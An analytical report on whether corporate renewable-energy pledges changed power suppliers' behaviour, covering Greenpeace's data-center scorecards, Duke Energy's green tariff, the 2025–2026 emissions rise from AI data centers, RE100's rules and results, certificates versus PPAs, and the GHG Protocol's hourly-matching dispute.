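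Between 2011 and 2017 Greenpeace published a series of scorecards on the data center industry. The first, *How dirty is your data?* (Cook and Van Horn 2011), rated ten companies. Greenpeace estimated each company's reliance on coal from published figures on its data centers' power use and utilities' reports of their energy sources. Apple's reliance was the highest at 54.5%, compared with 53.2% for Facebook, 34.7% for Google and 28.5% for Amazon. Greenpeace also gave Facebook an F for its choice of data center sites.

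The Register (2011) objected that these companies probably depended on coal no more than any other business or the average home. That was a reasonable point about a company's existing power supply, but Greenpeace was complaining that companies free to choose their locations had sought cheap power and ended up on coal-heavy grids.

Greenpeace's *How Clean is Your Cloud?* (2012) gave each company a clean energy index, estimates of its reliance on coal and nuclear power, and separate grades for transparency, siting, efficiency, and renewables and advocacy. The later scorecards, called *Clicking Clean*, combined such grades into one. Tech Monitor gives the weights:

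| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Renewable energy procurement, including the current energy mix | 30% |
| Transparency | 20% |
| Renewable energy commitment and siting policy | 20% |
| Advocacy | 20% |
| Energy efficiency and emissions cuts | 10% |

To calculate the index, Greenpeace sampled sites from the company's previous five years of investments and estimated each site's electricity demand and the renewable share of its supply. If the index weights sites by size, a company with a 60-megawatt site on 20% renewable power and a 40-megawatt site on 90% would score 48%.

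Three of the categories, worth 60% of the grade, rewarded a company for what it disclosed, promised or lobbied for. A company could therefore score well while its utilities went on burning coal. This design made sense for a campaign to get companies to press their utilities, but it makes the grades poor evidence that the utilities changed.

### Apple, Google and Amazon

After the April 2012 scorecard, Apple quickly committed to a "coal-free" iCloud running entirely on renewable power, so Greenpeace graded the company again, according to its *Apple Clean Energy Road Map* (2012). Apple avoided some of the trouble with local monopolies by building its own solar farms near its data center in Maiden, North Carolina. It reached 100% renewable power across its data centers in 2013, according to ITPro Today's *Lobbied by Google, Apple, Duke Pumps $500M Into Renewable Energy* (2014). Its chief executive,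 Tim Cook, told shareholders who disliked the policy that they could invest in another company.

According to techpartner.news, Google signed its first wind power contract in 2010, which was before the first scorecard. But the site dates serious action by both Google and Apple to 2012, after Facebook's pledge.

Amazon held out longest, but in November 2014 it promised to use only renewable power, again without setting a date. Greenpeace still gave it one of the two Fs for transparency in the 2015 scorecard. DatacenterDynamics' *Greenpeace finds a new cloud villain* (2015) called Amazon's low grade for efficiency unfair, arguing that any company running data centers on that scale watches its power bills.

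The 2017 edition of *Clicking Clean* (Cook, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gave Apple, Google and Facebook an A, Microsoft a B and Amazon a C. By then Amazon had signed large wind contracts in North Carolina and Texas, but it got another F for transparency. Greenpeace said it could not tell whether Amazon's cloud was becoming cleaner, because the company disclosed so little and was growing fast in places like Virginia, according to *Apple, Facebook, and Google Top Greenpeace Energy Report Card* (Darrow, 2017). In 2011 Amazon's estimated coal share had been the lowest of the four large companies, so its bad grades had a good deal to do with how little it disclosed.

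By the 2017 edition, nearly 20 internet companies had committed to 100% renewable power. Greenpeace acknowledged that much of the industry was still growing in Virginia and Asia, where utilities offered little or no renewable energy. Companies would have avoided those places if they had strongly preferred to build where they could get renewable power.

### Duke Energy's green tariff

The clearest sign of a utility changing what it offered customers comes from North Carolina, where Google, Apple and Facebook all had data centers. In April 2013 Google announced a $600 million expansion of its site in Lenoir. As part of the announcement, Duke Energy committed to a program that would let large customers buy renewable power from it. Under this kind of program, called a green tariff, the customer pays a special rate and the utility buys renewable power on its behalf.

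Duke filed its proposal that November, according to Google's *An update on our efforts to expand options for companies* (2013). The regulator approved the proposal, called the Green Source Rider, on 19 December.

Only business customers that had added at least one megawatt of demand since June 2012 could join the program, and only for the added demand, according to DatacenterDynamics. Duke could not count the renewable power toward the share that state law already required it to supply. This rule helped ensure that Google paid for additional renewable power, not for plants that Duke had to have anyway. The UNC School of Government reported that Google did not want to buy only renewable power certificates, and hoped that buying the power as well would help move the market.

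The first announced contract under the tariff paid for a 61-megawatt solar plant in Rutherford County, which would meet part of the expanded data center's demand. A Duke vice president said in ENF Solar's *Duke Energy, Google team up on solar power project in N.C* that Google "was a driver" of the request for the tariff. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, also said that Duke had acted at the request of customers like Google. Duke's statement is fairly strong evidence that Google helped bring about the tariff, though Duke also had reason to flatter a large customer.

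Duke gave up very little, because only the participants pay for the renewable power, and in return it got a much bigger customer. Greenpeace praised Google, Apple, Facebook and the state university system for pushing Duke, but it wanted Duke to move away from its coal, gas and nuclear plants, and the tariff did not close any of them.

Duke announced a $500 million investment in renewable energy in 2014, the largest it had ever made. ITPro Today suggested that the technology companies' lobbying had worked. The investment is weaker evidence of their influence than the tariff is, because Duke also had to meet the state's renewable requirement and might have invested as much without the companies.

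Other utilities faced similar pressure. RMI's *Buying Renewables Through Utilities* (2013) described large customers increasingly urging utilities to offer clean energy programs. But a green tariff adds new plants only if its rules require them. Ouzts's *Decision looms on Duke Energy's bid to use green tariffs* reported that under a later Duke proposal, customers who paid extra would only have helped the company comply with the state's carbon law.

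### How much Greenpeace caused

The evidence is mostly timing and statements by the people involved, so it is weaker than the satellite studies of soy and palm oil. Almost every large technology company was on the scorecards, so there is no obvious comparison group.

Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. Facebook started the Open Compute Project months before the settlement, and Luleå's cold climate and plentiful hydropower were good reasons to build there. Google, which did the most to influence Duke, had been buying wind power since 2010 and was never the target of a campaign like the one against Facebook.

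Wind and solar power also became much cheaper over the following decade, and the companies were counting on it. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, set a goal of net-zero emissions. Two of its executives later wrote that they had "anticipated steady growth, falling clean energy costs" and helpful changes in the wider system.

Lower prices explain why companies bought renewable power better than they explain why companies made public promises to do so. A company that buys wind power because it is cheap does not need to announce a 100% renewable goal or lobby a utility for a new tariff. Facebook announced its goal on the day Greenpeace called off its campaign, and Apple made its pledge while Greenpeace was publicly grading the company.

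The campaigns probably brought these commitments forward and made them more ambitious, while cheaper power made them affordable. Amazon was an exception, as years of bad grades led only to a vague promise and little disclosure. A group of its own employees spurred its 2019 climate pledge, according to The Spokesman-Review.

### The pledges under AI demand

Since 2024 the companies have been building data centers for AI much faster than they planned when they set their goals. In the latest annual reports, which cover 2025, emissions rose at all four of the largest builders:

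| Company | Rise in emissions, 2025 | Main climate goal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18% | Halve emissions from the 2019 level, and run on carbon-free energy at all hours, by 2030 | Kept |
| Microsoft | 25% | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Kept, but a related clean-power target was in doubt |
| Amazon | 16% | Net zero by 2040 | Kept |
| Meta | 45% | Net zero by 2030 | Under review |

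Most of the increase in emissions at Google and Meta came from making chips and servers and constructing buildings, which the electricity pledges did not cover. Google's electricity use rose by 37% to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, but its reported emissions from electricity fell by 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

That fall in reported emissions looks better than what happened on the grids because Google's accounting credits it with clean power it has bought. Google got about 65% of its electricity from carbon-free sources in 2025, down from 66% the year before, according to ESG Dive. Since its total use rose by 37%, its use of electricity from other sources must have grown by roughly 40%.

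Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, its largest annual total. According to a note in Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), the figure includes storage and agreements that give Google only certificates. Google aims to halve its overall emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but they are 81% above that level.

Microsoft's reported emissions from electricity rose by 945% in one year, while its electricity use rose by 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). The main reason was that Microsoft paused its use of unbundled certificates that did not help to add new plants. Unbundled certificates let a company claim renewable power that another customer may have used. Electricity went from nearly 2% of Microsoft's total emissions to 13%, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026).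 Total emissions rose from 16 million tons in 2024 to 20 million in 2025, and electricity accounts for more than half of that increase.

So part of Microsoft's bad year came from more honest accounting, and its earlier figures had made its power look cleaner than it was. The company still says it matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy. It also has a stricter target of matching its use hour by hour by 2030, which would stop it from counting afternoon solar power against gas power used at night. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was considering delaying or dropping this target. It had made no final decision, according to Reuters' *Microsoft may shelve 2030 clean energy target as AI lifts power use* (2026).

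*Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Amazon's emissions reached 80.8 million tons, up 58% since 2019, and that its sustainability chief expects them to keep rising for years. Emissions from purchased electricity rose 34%, according to *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* (Trellis, 2026), although Amazon says it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. Amazon does not publish separate emissions for its cloud business, an omission Greenpeace had complained about.

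Meta has gone furthest in reconsidering its promise. In its report of 19 November 2026, the company said it was "re-evaluating" its 2030 goal and interim targets, and gave no date for a decision, according to Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026). Meta's emissions were 21.7 million tons, or 11.8 million after counting its clean energy purchases and other measures, according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta rivede il net zero 2030* (2026). The company has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean power, but only about 12 are running.

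Apple, Greenpeace's best pupil in 2015, set its own goal in 2020 of becoming carbon neutral across its whole business by 2030.

### New gas plants and nuclear contracts

The supplier's conduct is easier to see in the plants that utilities and power companies are now building. *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to buy power for a new data center complex from a huge gas plant that Chevron plans in West Texas. Another planned Microsoft data center, in West Virginia, will also rely on gas. Microsoft's sustainability chief said the company had to balance its climate goals with reliability and the need to bring power online quickly.

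Google has not ruled out gas in the short term, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). Meta says it may use gas where utilities can't deliver power fast enough. Several such projects are under way, and most of their emissions will appear only in later reports. In Louisiana, where Meta plans a $27 billion data center, the local utility intends to build three gas turbines. In Nebraska, Meta's growing demand has delayed the closure of a coal plant. The Louisiana and Nebraska examples come from PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta*, an investor resolution that asked Meta to explain how it would meet its climate goal.

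After Greenpeace's Unfriend Coal campaign, Facebook agreed in 2011 to encourage other large electricity users to develop clean energy instead of building or restarting coal plants. It never promised to leave a utility that kept an old coal plant open, as in Nebraska, and a company that needs power quickly now has even less reason to threaten to leave.

The companies have also turned to nuclear power. Google made a deal to restart a damaged plant in Iowa, broke ground on a small reactor project in Tennessee and signed a contract for 200 megawatts of fusion power, which no one yet sells commercially. In January 2026 Meta announced projects to keep existing nuclear plants running longer and to develop new designs. Microsoft also wants more nuclear and geothermal power.

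Nuclear plants emit no carbon as they run, and unlike wind and solar they can supply a data center in any weather and at any hour. Greenpeace, however, marked companies down for relying on nuclear power and listed Duke's nuclear plants with its polluting ones. Google's target for 2030 and much of Microsoft's recent language refer to "carbon-free" electricity, a wider category than the renewable power that Facebook promised in 2011. This may be better for the climate, but the companies are no longer working toward quite the goal the campaigners asked for.

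Some of the recent complaints have come from employees and investors. In July 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice said Amazon's claim to match its data centers' power with renewables was misleading, because most of its American data centers are in regions that get much of their electricity from gas. At Google's 2026 annual meeting, investors proposed that the company disclose more about its net-zero plans and its use of AI, but the proposals failed.

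## RE100 and the effect of corporate renewable electricity purchases

RE100 is a shared version of the renewable energy promises that Facebook, Apple and Amazon made separately. Its members pledge to use only renewable electricity throughout their business by a stated year and to report their progress annually. Climate Group, a British charity, launched RE100 in 2014 and runs it with CDP, which collects environmental data from companies.

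The forest pledges aimed to prevent deforestation, so a soy trader who bought only from old farmland was doing what the campaigners wanted. RE100 aims to get new wind and solar plants built, and buying power from existing plants can defeat that purpose. For most of RE100's history, a member could keep its pledge by buying all its power from a fifty-year-old dam, which gave no one a reason to build a new plant.

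### Who can join and what members promise

To join RE100, a company normally has to use at least 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 50 if it is Japanese, according to *RE100について*, a guide for companies from Japan's environment ministry. Smaller companies can join if they are well known, or important in a region or industry that RE100 wants to influence. RE100 turns away companies that work only in fossil fuels, aviation, weapons, gambling or tobacco, and those that earn most of their money by generating power. Members may not lobby for fossil fuels or against renewables.

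The original deadline for reaching 100% was 2050. Since March 2025, new members have had to choose 2040 or earlier and promise 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. Companies based in Asia, Africa or South America can still ask for a date up to 2050, and many older members have kept their existing dates.

Wind, solar, geothermal and ocean power count toward the RE100 target, as do hydropower and biomass from sustainable sources. Nuclear power does not count, so Google's and Meta's reactor deals will not help them meet the target. From 2027, members will no longer get credit for biomass burned alongside coal.

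RE100 also lets members get no more than 15% of their electricity from plants more than 15 years old, apart from some exempt contracts. This limit first affected members' scores in the reporting round for 2025.

RE100 does not penalize members that miss their targets. Instead, it publishes a table every year showing each member's target date, the percentage of its electricity that RE100 recognizes as renewable, and the reasons for any claims RE100 rejected, according to Climate Group's *How RE100 members are held to account* (2026). RE100 will endorse a company's public claim of success only if it matches this assessment. The table also included members' own figures until RE100 dropped them in the 2025 edition.

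Members can also move their dates. In the reporting round for 2024, eight chose an earlier year and seven a later one.

### How far the members have got

RE100 had 442 members in May 2025, when it released its *2024 RE100 Annual disclosure report* (Climate Group, 2025), the latest edition Climate Group listed as of mid-2026. Membership has stopped growing. Japan's environment ministry counted 443 members in March 2026, one fewer than a year earlier. Japan has overtaken the United States as the country with the most members, by 95 to 90.

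Companies are still joining RE100. The Indonesian paper company APP Group signed up in October 2026, according to JPNN's *Gabung RE100, APP Group Memperkuat Transisi ke Energi Terbarukan*. APP belongs to Sinar Mas, the conglomerate whose palm oil arm lost its contracts with Unilever and Nestlé after Greenpeace's campaigns.

The 405 members that reported data for the 2024 edition used 545 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, about 2% of what the world generates. They claimed that 53% of it was renewable, up from 41% four editions earlier, but RE100 recognized only 42%.

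Most of the gap between what members claim and what RE100 can confirm comes from missing information. RE100 checks that a company bought its renewable power in the same market where it used the electricity, which it can't do unless the company reports how much it used in each country. Eight companies gave no such breakdown, including Microsoft, Starbucks, the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev and Google's parent, Alphabet. Seventy-eight members said they had already reached 100%, and RE100 could confirm this for 32 of them. Those 32 were mostly small users, together consuming 4 TWh, compared with 96 TWh for all 78.

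The averages also change as companies join and leave, so Climate Group followed 305 members that reported in three successive editions. Over two years, these companies' own estimate of their renewable share rose from 48% to 58%, but the share RE100 recognized rose only from 41% to 44%. Their total electricity use grew by 12%, so their use of power that RE100 could not confirm as renewable also rose, by roughly 6%. Some of this growth came from mergers and acquisitions, which affected at least 88 of the companies.

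### How companies buy renewable power

A grid mixes the power from all its plants, so companies use certificates to settle who may claim the renewable part. The owner of a renewable plant can obtain one certificate for every megawatt-hour (MWh) the plant generates, then sell the certificate with the power or separately. To claim the power, a company cancels the certificate so that nobody else can use it.

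An unbundled certificate is one that a company buys separately from the electricity. The buyer keeps its ordinary electricity supply, which may come from coal, and pays a renewable plant somewhere else for the right to call that supply renewable.

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract with a particular power plant, often signed before the plant is built. In a physical PPA, the company takes the electricity as well as the certificates. In a virtual PPA, it takes the certificates and guarantees the plant a price for its electricity. If the agreed price is €60 per MWh and the market price is €45, the company pays the plant €15 per MWh. If the market price is €70, the plant pays the company €10 per MWh. The company still buys its electricity from its usual supplier.

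Members can also generate power themselves or buy it from an electricity retailer or utility, for example through a green tariff like Duke Energy's. A few use a grid whose normal supply is already almost entirely renewable. The 2024 edition recorded these volumes:

| Source of members' renewable power | TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | 108 | 39% |
| Contracts with retailers or utilities | 80 | 29% |
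| PPAs | 75 | 27% |
| Normal grid supply | 7 | 3% |
| Members' own plants | 6 | 2% |

Two editions earlier, PPAs supplied 35% of the total. Climate Group attributes the decline to RE100's growth in Asian countries where PPAs are hard to get. That is probably part of the reason, but the 305 long-standing members also got hardly any more power from PPAs than two years before. They met their growing demand mainly with unbundled certificates and retail contracts.

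### An old dam and a new wind farm

Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh of electricity a year and wants to keep its pledge as cheaply as possible. S&P Global assessed European certificates at about €0.20 per MWh at the end of 2025, although the price rose above €1 a few months later. At €0.20, the company can cover all its electricity with certificates from an old dam for €20,000 a year. The dam's owner recovered the construction costs long ago and will run it whenever there is enough water, so the payment slightly increases the owner's income but doesn't lead to any new renewable capacity.

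Now suppose the company signs a 15-year PPA with a developer who wants to build a 33-megawatt wind farm, which will cost €50 million and generate about 100 GWh a year. The company agrees to pay €60 per MWh, or €6 million a year. Ordinary power would have cost €55 per MWh, so keeping the pledge this way costs an extra €500,000 a year.

The contract helps the developer mostly by reassuring a bank. Running the farm costs €1.5 million a year, which leaves €4.5 million to repay a loan. If the bank wants that income to be 1.3 times the repayments, it will accept repayments of about €3.5 million a year. At 5% interest over 15 years, that is enough to repay a loan of about €36 million, and the developer has to raise the other €14 million.

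Without the contract, the bank has to allow for years of low electricity prices. It might assume that the farm will earn only €35 per MWh, which leaves €2 million a year after running costs. It might also want a bigger margin, with income at 1.8 times the repayments. It would then lend less than €12 million, and the developer would need to find more than €38 million, which many developers could not do.

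| Illustrative figures | Certificates from the dam | PPA with the wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Additional cost to the company per year | €20,000 | €500,000 |
| Length of commitment | One year | 15 years |
| Share of power that counted before the age limit | 100% | 100% |
| Share that counts now | 15% | 100% |
| New capacity | None | Up to 33 MW |

RE100's age limit makes the dam much less useful to the company, but the company could still score 100% cheaply by buying certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm, without anyone building a new plant. Buying certificates from the new farm would hardly help finance it either, since €20,000 is about 0.3% of the €6 million a year that the farm earns under the PPA. A developer could not borrow much against the certificate income, especially when the certificate price can rise fivefold within months.

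The power purchase agreement adds 33 megawatts only if the farm would not have been built without it. If the developer could have found another buyer or a government subsidy, the company paid €500,000 a year for a better claim to power that would have existed anyway.

The state water company K-water was the first in Korea to reach 100% renewable electricity. 최 and 김 reported in *수자원공사, 국내 첫 글로벌 RE100 인증…재생에너지 전환 선도* that it generated 1,833 GWh in a year when it used 1,747 GWh, and that nearly three-quarters of its capacity is hydropower. A water company that already runs dams can meet the RE100 pledge without changing much.

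Amorepacific, a cosmetics company, got 5% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2020, joined RE100 in 2021 and reached 100% in 2025. It signed physical and virtual PPAs and installed more of its own solar panels, according to 김 in *아모레퍼시픽, ‘RE100’ 공식 검증…국내 민간기업 최초*. The purchases came after the pledge, which is consistent with the pledge having caused them.

### Research on certificates and PPAs

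Researchers have mostly been skeptical of certificates. In *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014) modeled the finances of American wind projects and concluded that income from certificates sold to voluntary buyers probably would not have changed a developer's decision to build.

Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with emissions targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether such targets are in line with international climate goals. These companies reported that emissions from the energy they bought fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without counting renewable energy certificates, the fall was about 10%. The researchers calculated that if companies kept using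 certificates at the same rate, 42% of the cuts they had promised in these emissions would not happen in reality.

The study took from earlier research the conclusion that certificates generally don't lead anyone to build a plant, and calculated what that meant for the companies' accounts. It did not test the conclusion itself, so the 42% is too high if certificates do add some plants. The earlier research also dates from years of low certificate prices, and a lasting rise would give developers more reason to consider certificates when deciding whether to build.

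The case for PPAs is stronger, because lenders can rely on the contract and, in members' data, PPAs go with newer plants. But most new plants would find some buyer, so a new plant with a PPA is weak evidence that the PPA caused it to be built. Xu, Manocha and colleagues (2024), in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, tested this with a computer model that chooses which power plants investors build. When simulated buyers paid for enough new renewable power to match their annual use, emissions fell little in the long run, because their plants mostly replaced others that investors would have built anyway. Buyers who matched their use hour by hour cut emissions much more, but at a higher cost.

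These results depend on what the model assumes would be profitable without the buyers. Where solar power is already the cheapest choice, a company that pays for more of it mainly replaces investment that someone else would have made. Where developers can't cover their costs at market prices, a PPA could get a project built that otherwise wouldn't be. Parts of Europe moved toward the second case in 2025. Solar farms in Spain and Germany generate most of their power during the same hours, which lowers the price they get, and S&P Global reported a widening gap between that price and what new projects need. Companies responded by asking for shorter contracts and more protection against losses. Such contracts give lenders less security, so buyers were offering less support when new projects might have needed it most.

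As with the data center companies, cheap power may explain some of the purchases better than the pledge does. In a 2021 RE100 survey, about 40% of the members that answered a question about costs said buying renewable power had lowered them, according to Japan's environment ministry. PPAs and members' own plants were the most likely to save money.

The data on plant ages are inconclusive. Climate Group reported that 63% of members' renewable power came from plants less than 15 years old, up from 53% a year earlier, and attributed this to members preparing for the age limit. But members also reported plant ages for 73% of their purchases, up from 52%, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. The average age of the plants rose from 11 years to 13.

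In some countries, companies have few alternatives to certificates. Most of the companies that the World Resources Institute surveyed in Indonesia considered unbundled certificates their best short-term option, according to The Jakarta Post's *WRI Indonesia launches working paper on corporate green power demand* (2026). If certificates didn't count there, companies might press for better options, or they might give up on renewable power until better options were available.

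### The argument from combined demand

Climate Group responds to skeptics that a group of large buyers can achieve more than their purchases do directly, because it gives developers confidence and governments a reason to change the rules. On this view, certificates let companies stay in the coalition while they wait for better options.

Companies have sometimes pooled their purchases. In 2017 the chemical companies AkzoNobel and DSM joined Google and Philips to sign long contracts with two Dutch wind projects with a combined capacity of more than 140 megawatts. Each company could commit to buying less than a whole wind farm's output, and the developers got several reliable customers.

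BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 55.9 gigawatts of clean power that companies contracted to buy in 2025, 10% less than the year before. Large technology companies accounted for 49% of the 2025 total. The market therefore depends heavily on a few buyers whose emissions are rising as they build data centers for AI. Meta alone contracted for 10.6 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Energy Transition Highlights* (2026). Only 25 of the 200 digital companies that the International Telecommunication Union and the World Benchmarking Alliance assessed reported using 100% renewable electricity in 2024, according to IT-Online's *Digital companies’ emission reductions lag climate commitments* (2026).

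Governments still drive far more renewable construction than companies do. China added 134 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the first half of 2024, more than twice what companies worldwide contracted for in all of 2025.

Japan's environment ministry goes further, arguing in its guide that buyers outside Japan, by voicing their demand early, together stimulated their markets and brought down the cost of renewable power. It says more Japanese members could do the same at home. The guide's chart shows generation costs falling around the world, but costs could have fallen the same way if manufacturers were simply getting better at making solar panels, so the chart doesn't show how much of the decline came from corporate buyers.

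### Whether RE100 changed policy in Asia

Climate Group also lobbies governments on its members' behalf, which could matter more than the purchases because a rule that makes PPAs easier would help every company in the country. In *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026), Climate Group claims influence in ten priority markets during 2025 and on more than five policies, targets and tariffs.

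South Korea is RE100's most prominent example of policy influence. A month before the new government took office in June 2025, the head of RE100 asked on national television for at least 33% renewable energy by 2030. The new president, Lee Jae-myung, then named RE100 in his inaugural speech as a way to make companies more competitive. By the end of the year, his government had prioritized a goal of 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. It had also removed the minimum size for PPAs with plants on a company's own site and begun testing a market to match buyers with generators.

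The speech is good evidence that RE100 has shaped how Korean politicians talk about electricity. The government is also planning "RE100 industrial complexes", industrial parks that run entirely on renewable power. The speech is much weaker evidence that RE100 caused the 100-gigawatt goal. A new president with different energy priorities is a simpler explanation, and Climate Group had asked for a target based on renewables' share of electricity, whereas the government set one for capacity.

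Other groups wanted the same things. The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), which represents corporate buyers, hosted an event in Seoul in February 2026 where its members and Korean companies supported the goal, according to CEBA's *Corporates Pledge Support of Clean Energy Goals in South Korea* (2026). Climate Group says that the PPA changes were "in line with" its recommendations, but this doesn't show that the recommendations influenced officials. Climate Group clearly has access to them. In April 2026 the climate ministry and RE100 held a joint policy meeting in Yeosu, according to ZDNet Korea's *기후부, AI 시대 대응 위한 ‘민관 고위급 에너지 정책’ 대화*.

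When RE100 members last reported, 70 of the 183 operating in Korea said they had trouble buying renewable power there, up from 39 in 2022, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly 4 in 10 firms participating in RE100 initiative face difficulties* (2026). Only 4% of members operating in Korea got all of their power there from renewable sources. These figures predate the new government's reforms, so they can't show whether the reforms worked.

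Grid fees and other charges remain an obstacle after those reforms. They add 18% to 27% to the price of power that a company buys through a PPA, according to the Federation of Korean Industries. In January 2026 the federation asked the government to waive these costs until Korean renewable power became competitive, as ZDNet Korea's *국내 RE100 이행장벽 세계 최고 수준…비용부담 낮춰야* (2026) reported.

Climate Group claims much less in Japan, where it says that officials at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry discussed how the country's certificate system could serve companies better, and that senior directors showed a "willingness to explore potential adjustments". The officials had not promised any changes. In 2018, Japan's environment ministry became the first public body to join RE100, but Climate Group's talks on certificates were with the economy ministry.

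Members have nonetheless bought more renewable power in Japan. The share of their electricity there recognized as renewable rose from 25% to 36% from one edition to the next. Japan also went from the most difficult market to the fourth most difficult, but Climate Group attributes this mainly to more members reporting trouble elsewhere.

The best evidence of influence comes from China. In 2020 Climate Group assessed China's green electricity certificates and found a risk of double counting, since a plant could sell both a certificate and a carbon credit for the same power. The certificates also had no expiry date. In 2024 the Chinese authorities limited them to two years and stopped plants from using both systems for the same power. In May 2025 the China Renewable Energy Engineering Institute and Climate Group jointly announced that the certificates met RE100's standard. The fixes to specific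 problems Climate Group had identified, together with the joint announcement, are much more convincing evidence than a policy that merely resembles a recommendation.

The change in China, however, was in how renewable power is accounted for. By mid-2024 China had already built 1,653 gigawatts of renewable capacity, well above its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts. Better certificates let companies make honest claims about that power and may make it easier to sell, but China was building very quickly without them.

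RE100 seems better at changing how companies can buy renewable power than how much of it a country builds. Taiwan introduced its first green tariff in 2025. Thailand started one the same year and is due to extend it to new plants. Climate Group takes some credit for both, but offers little evidence beyond its own account.

### The dispute over hourly matching

Whether companies buy certificates or sign PPAs depends partly on how they are allowed to count emissions. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that also underlies many official reporting rules. Under the protocol, a company reports emissions from purchased electricity, called Scope 2, in two ways, one based on the average mix of the local grid and the other on its contracts and certificates. The second method lets a company on a coal-heavy grid report nearly zero Scope 2 emissions.

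Under the current rules, a company needs to match its electricity use with renewable power only over a full year. A data center running at a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 MWh a day. A solar farm could generate the same amount by running at 300 megawatts for eight hours. Matched annually, the data center is 100% renewable. Matched hour by hour, it is renewable for only eight hours out of 24, or 33%, and for the rest of the day it uses whatever else is on the grid, often gas.

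In 2025 the GHG Protocol's board approved a proposal for public comment that would make most companies match certificates to the hour in which they used the power. The certificates would also have to come from plants that could plausibly have supplied those companies, according to its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. A company would then have a reason to pay for wind at night, batteries or nuclear power, because more solar alone would not cover the power it uses after dark.

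Large buyers disagree about hourly matching. Google already has an hourly target, but Meta prefers to match its total use over a year. Meta's head of clean energy told S&P Global that the company has had to be "nimble" because its power demand is growing so fast. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric warned in a letter that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy.

Climate Group described four camps in the debate. One wants finer matching of purchases with use, another wants to keep the present system, and a third would scrap the contract-based method. The fourth wants companies to report the overall effect of their power use and purchases on emissions. Under that approach, a Swedish company might get more credit for helping to build a solar farm on India's coal-heavy grid than for buying more hydropower at home. Hourly matching would give it no credit for the solar farm,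 because India's power can't reach Sweden.

Modeling by Xu and colleagues supports hourly matching, since annual matching had little effect in their model. But they assumed that buyers would pay the higher cost of hourly matching, and companies can abandon their targets or never set them. If strict rules drive away many small buyers, the remaining purchases could add less than the model predicts, and nobody can measure this before the rules exist.

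The consultation ran from October 2025 to the end of January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries (Morrison, 2026). Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, said a "plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard", but they disagreed on what it should require. According to Trellis, many respondents were worried about the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data, and some wanted hourly matching to be optional. The Protocol agreed to change the proposal, and a technical group is working on a compromise.

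The board originally expected final wording by mid-2026, according to GHG Protocol (2025). The Protocol now plans to merge its standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization and consult the public again in the second quarter of 2027.

RE100 still counts renewable power by the year, but some bodies have started to move toward hourly matching. SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now, but will require large electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation by the hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). More than 11,000 companies have SBTi-approved targets, so the disclosure rule could reach well beyond RE100's membership. In June 2026, Climate Group also launched a separate coalition for companies that want carbon-free power around the clock, whose members include Unilever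 and the drugmaker AstraZeneca (BusinessGreen, 2026, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*).

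## What the effective pledges had in common

Of the four pledges, only the soy moratorium had a large measured effect on suppliers. Researchers looked just as hard for an effect of the palm oil policies and could not detect one. Nobody has run a comparable test on the electricity pledges.

| | Soy moratorium | Palm oil policies (NDPE) | Data-center campaigns | RE100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Soy farmers in the Amazon | Palm growers | Electric utilities | Owners and developers of power plants |
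| What buyers asked for | No soy from land cleared after July 2008 | No clearing of forest or peat, no exploitation | Cleaner power | Renewable power for all of a member's use by a set year |
| Coverage | About 90% of the Amazon's soy | About 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia | Data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2011 | Members use about 2% of the world's electricity |
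| Who checks | One working group, with government satellites and land records | Each company, for its own suppliers | Greenpeace, which graded the buyers | RE100, from members' reports |
| Cost to the supplier | Low, with plenty of cleared land to plant | Low where little forest remained | Low, since participating customers paid | None, since certificates bring extra income |
| Measured effect | About 35% less clearing on land suitable for soy | No detectable difference from other growers | No estimate, but good evidence of one new tariff | No direct estimate; models suggest that annual matching adds little |
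| Durability | Nearly 20 years, until most traders left in 2026 | Still in force, but smaller traders are gaining share | Most goals still stand, but Meta is reviewing its own | Still in force, but members can move their dates |

### Five conditions

The moratorium's high coverage left blacklisted farmers few other buyers, but soy traders' commitments covered much less of the market across Brazil and the world. *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments* (Garrett, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports that these commitments covered 42% of Brazil's soy exports in 2016, and that companies with any deforestation policy handled only about 11% of the world's soy in 2017. The traders could therefore control the market in one region while growers elsewhere still had plenty of buyers for soy from newly cleared land. RE100's members are in a much weaker position, because they use only 2%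 of the world's electricity and a coal plant can easily do without them as customers.

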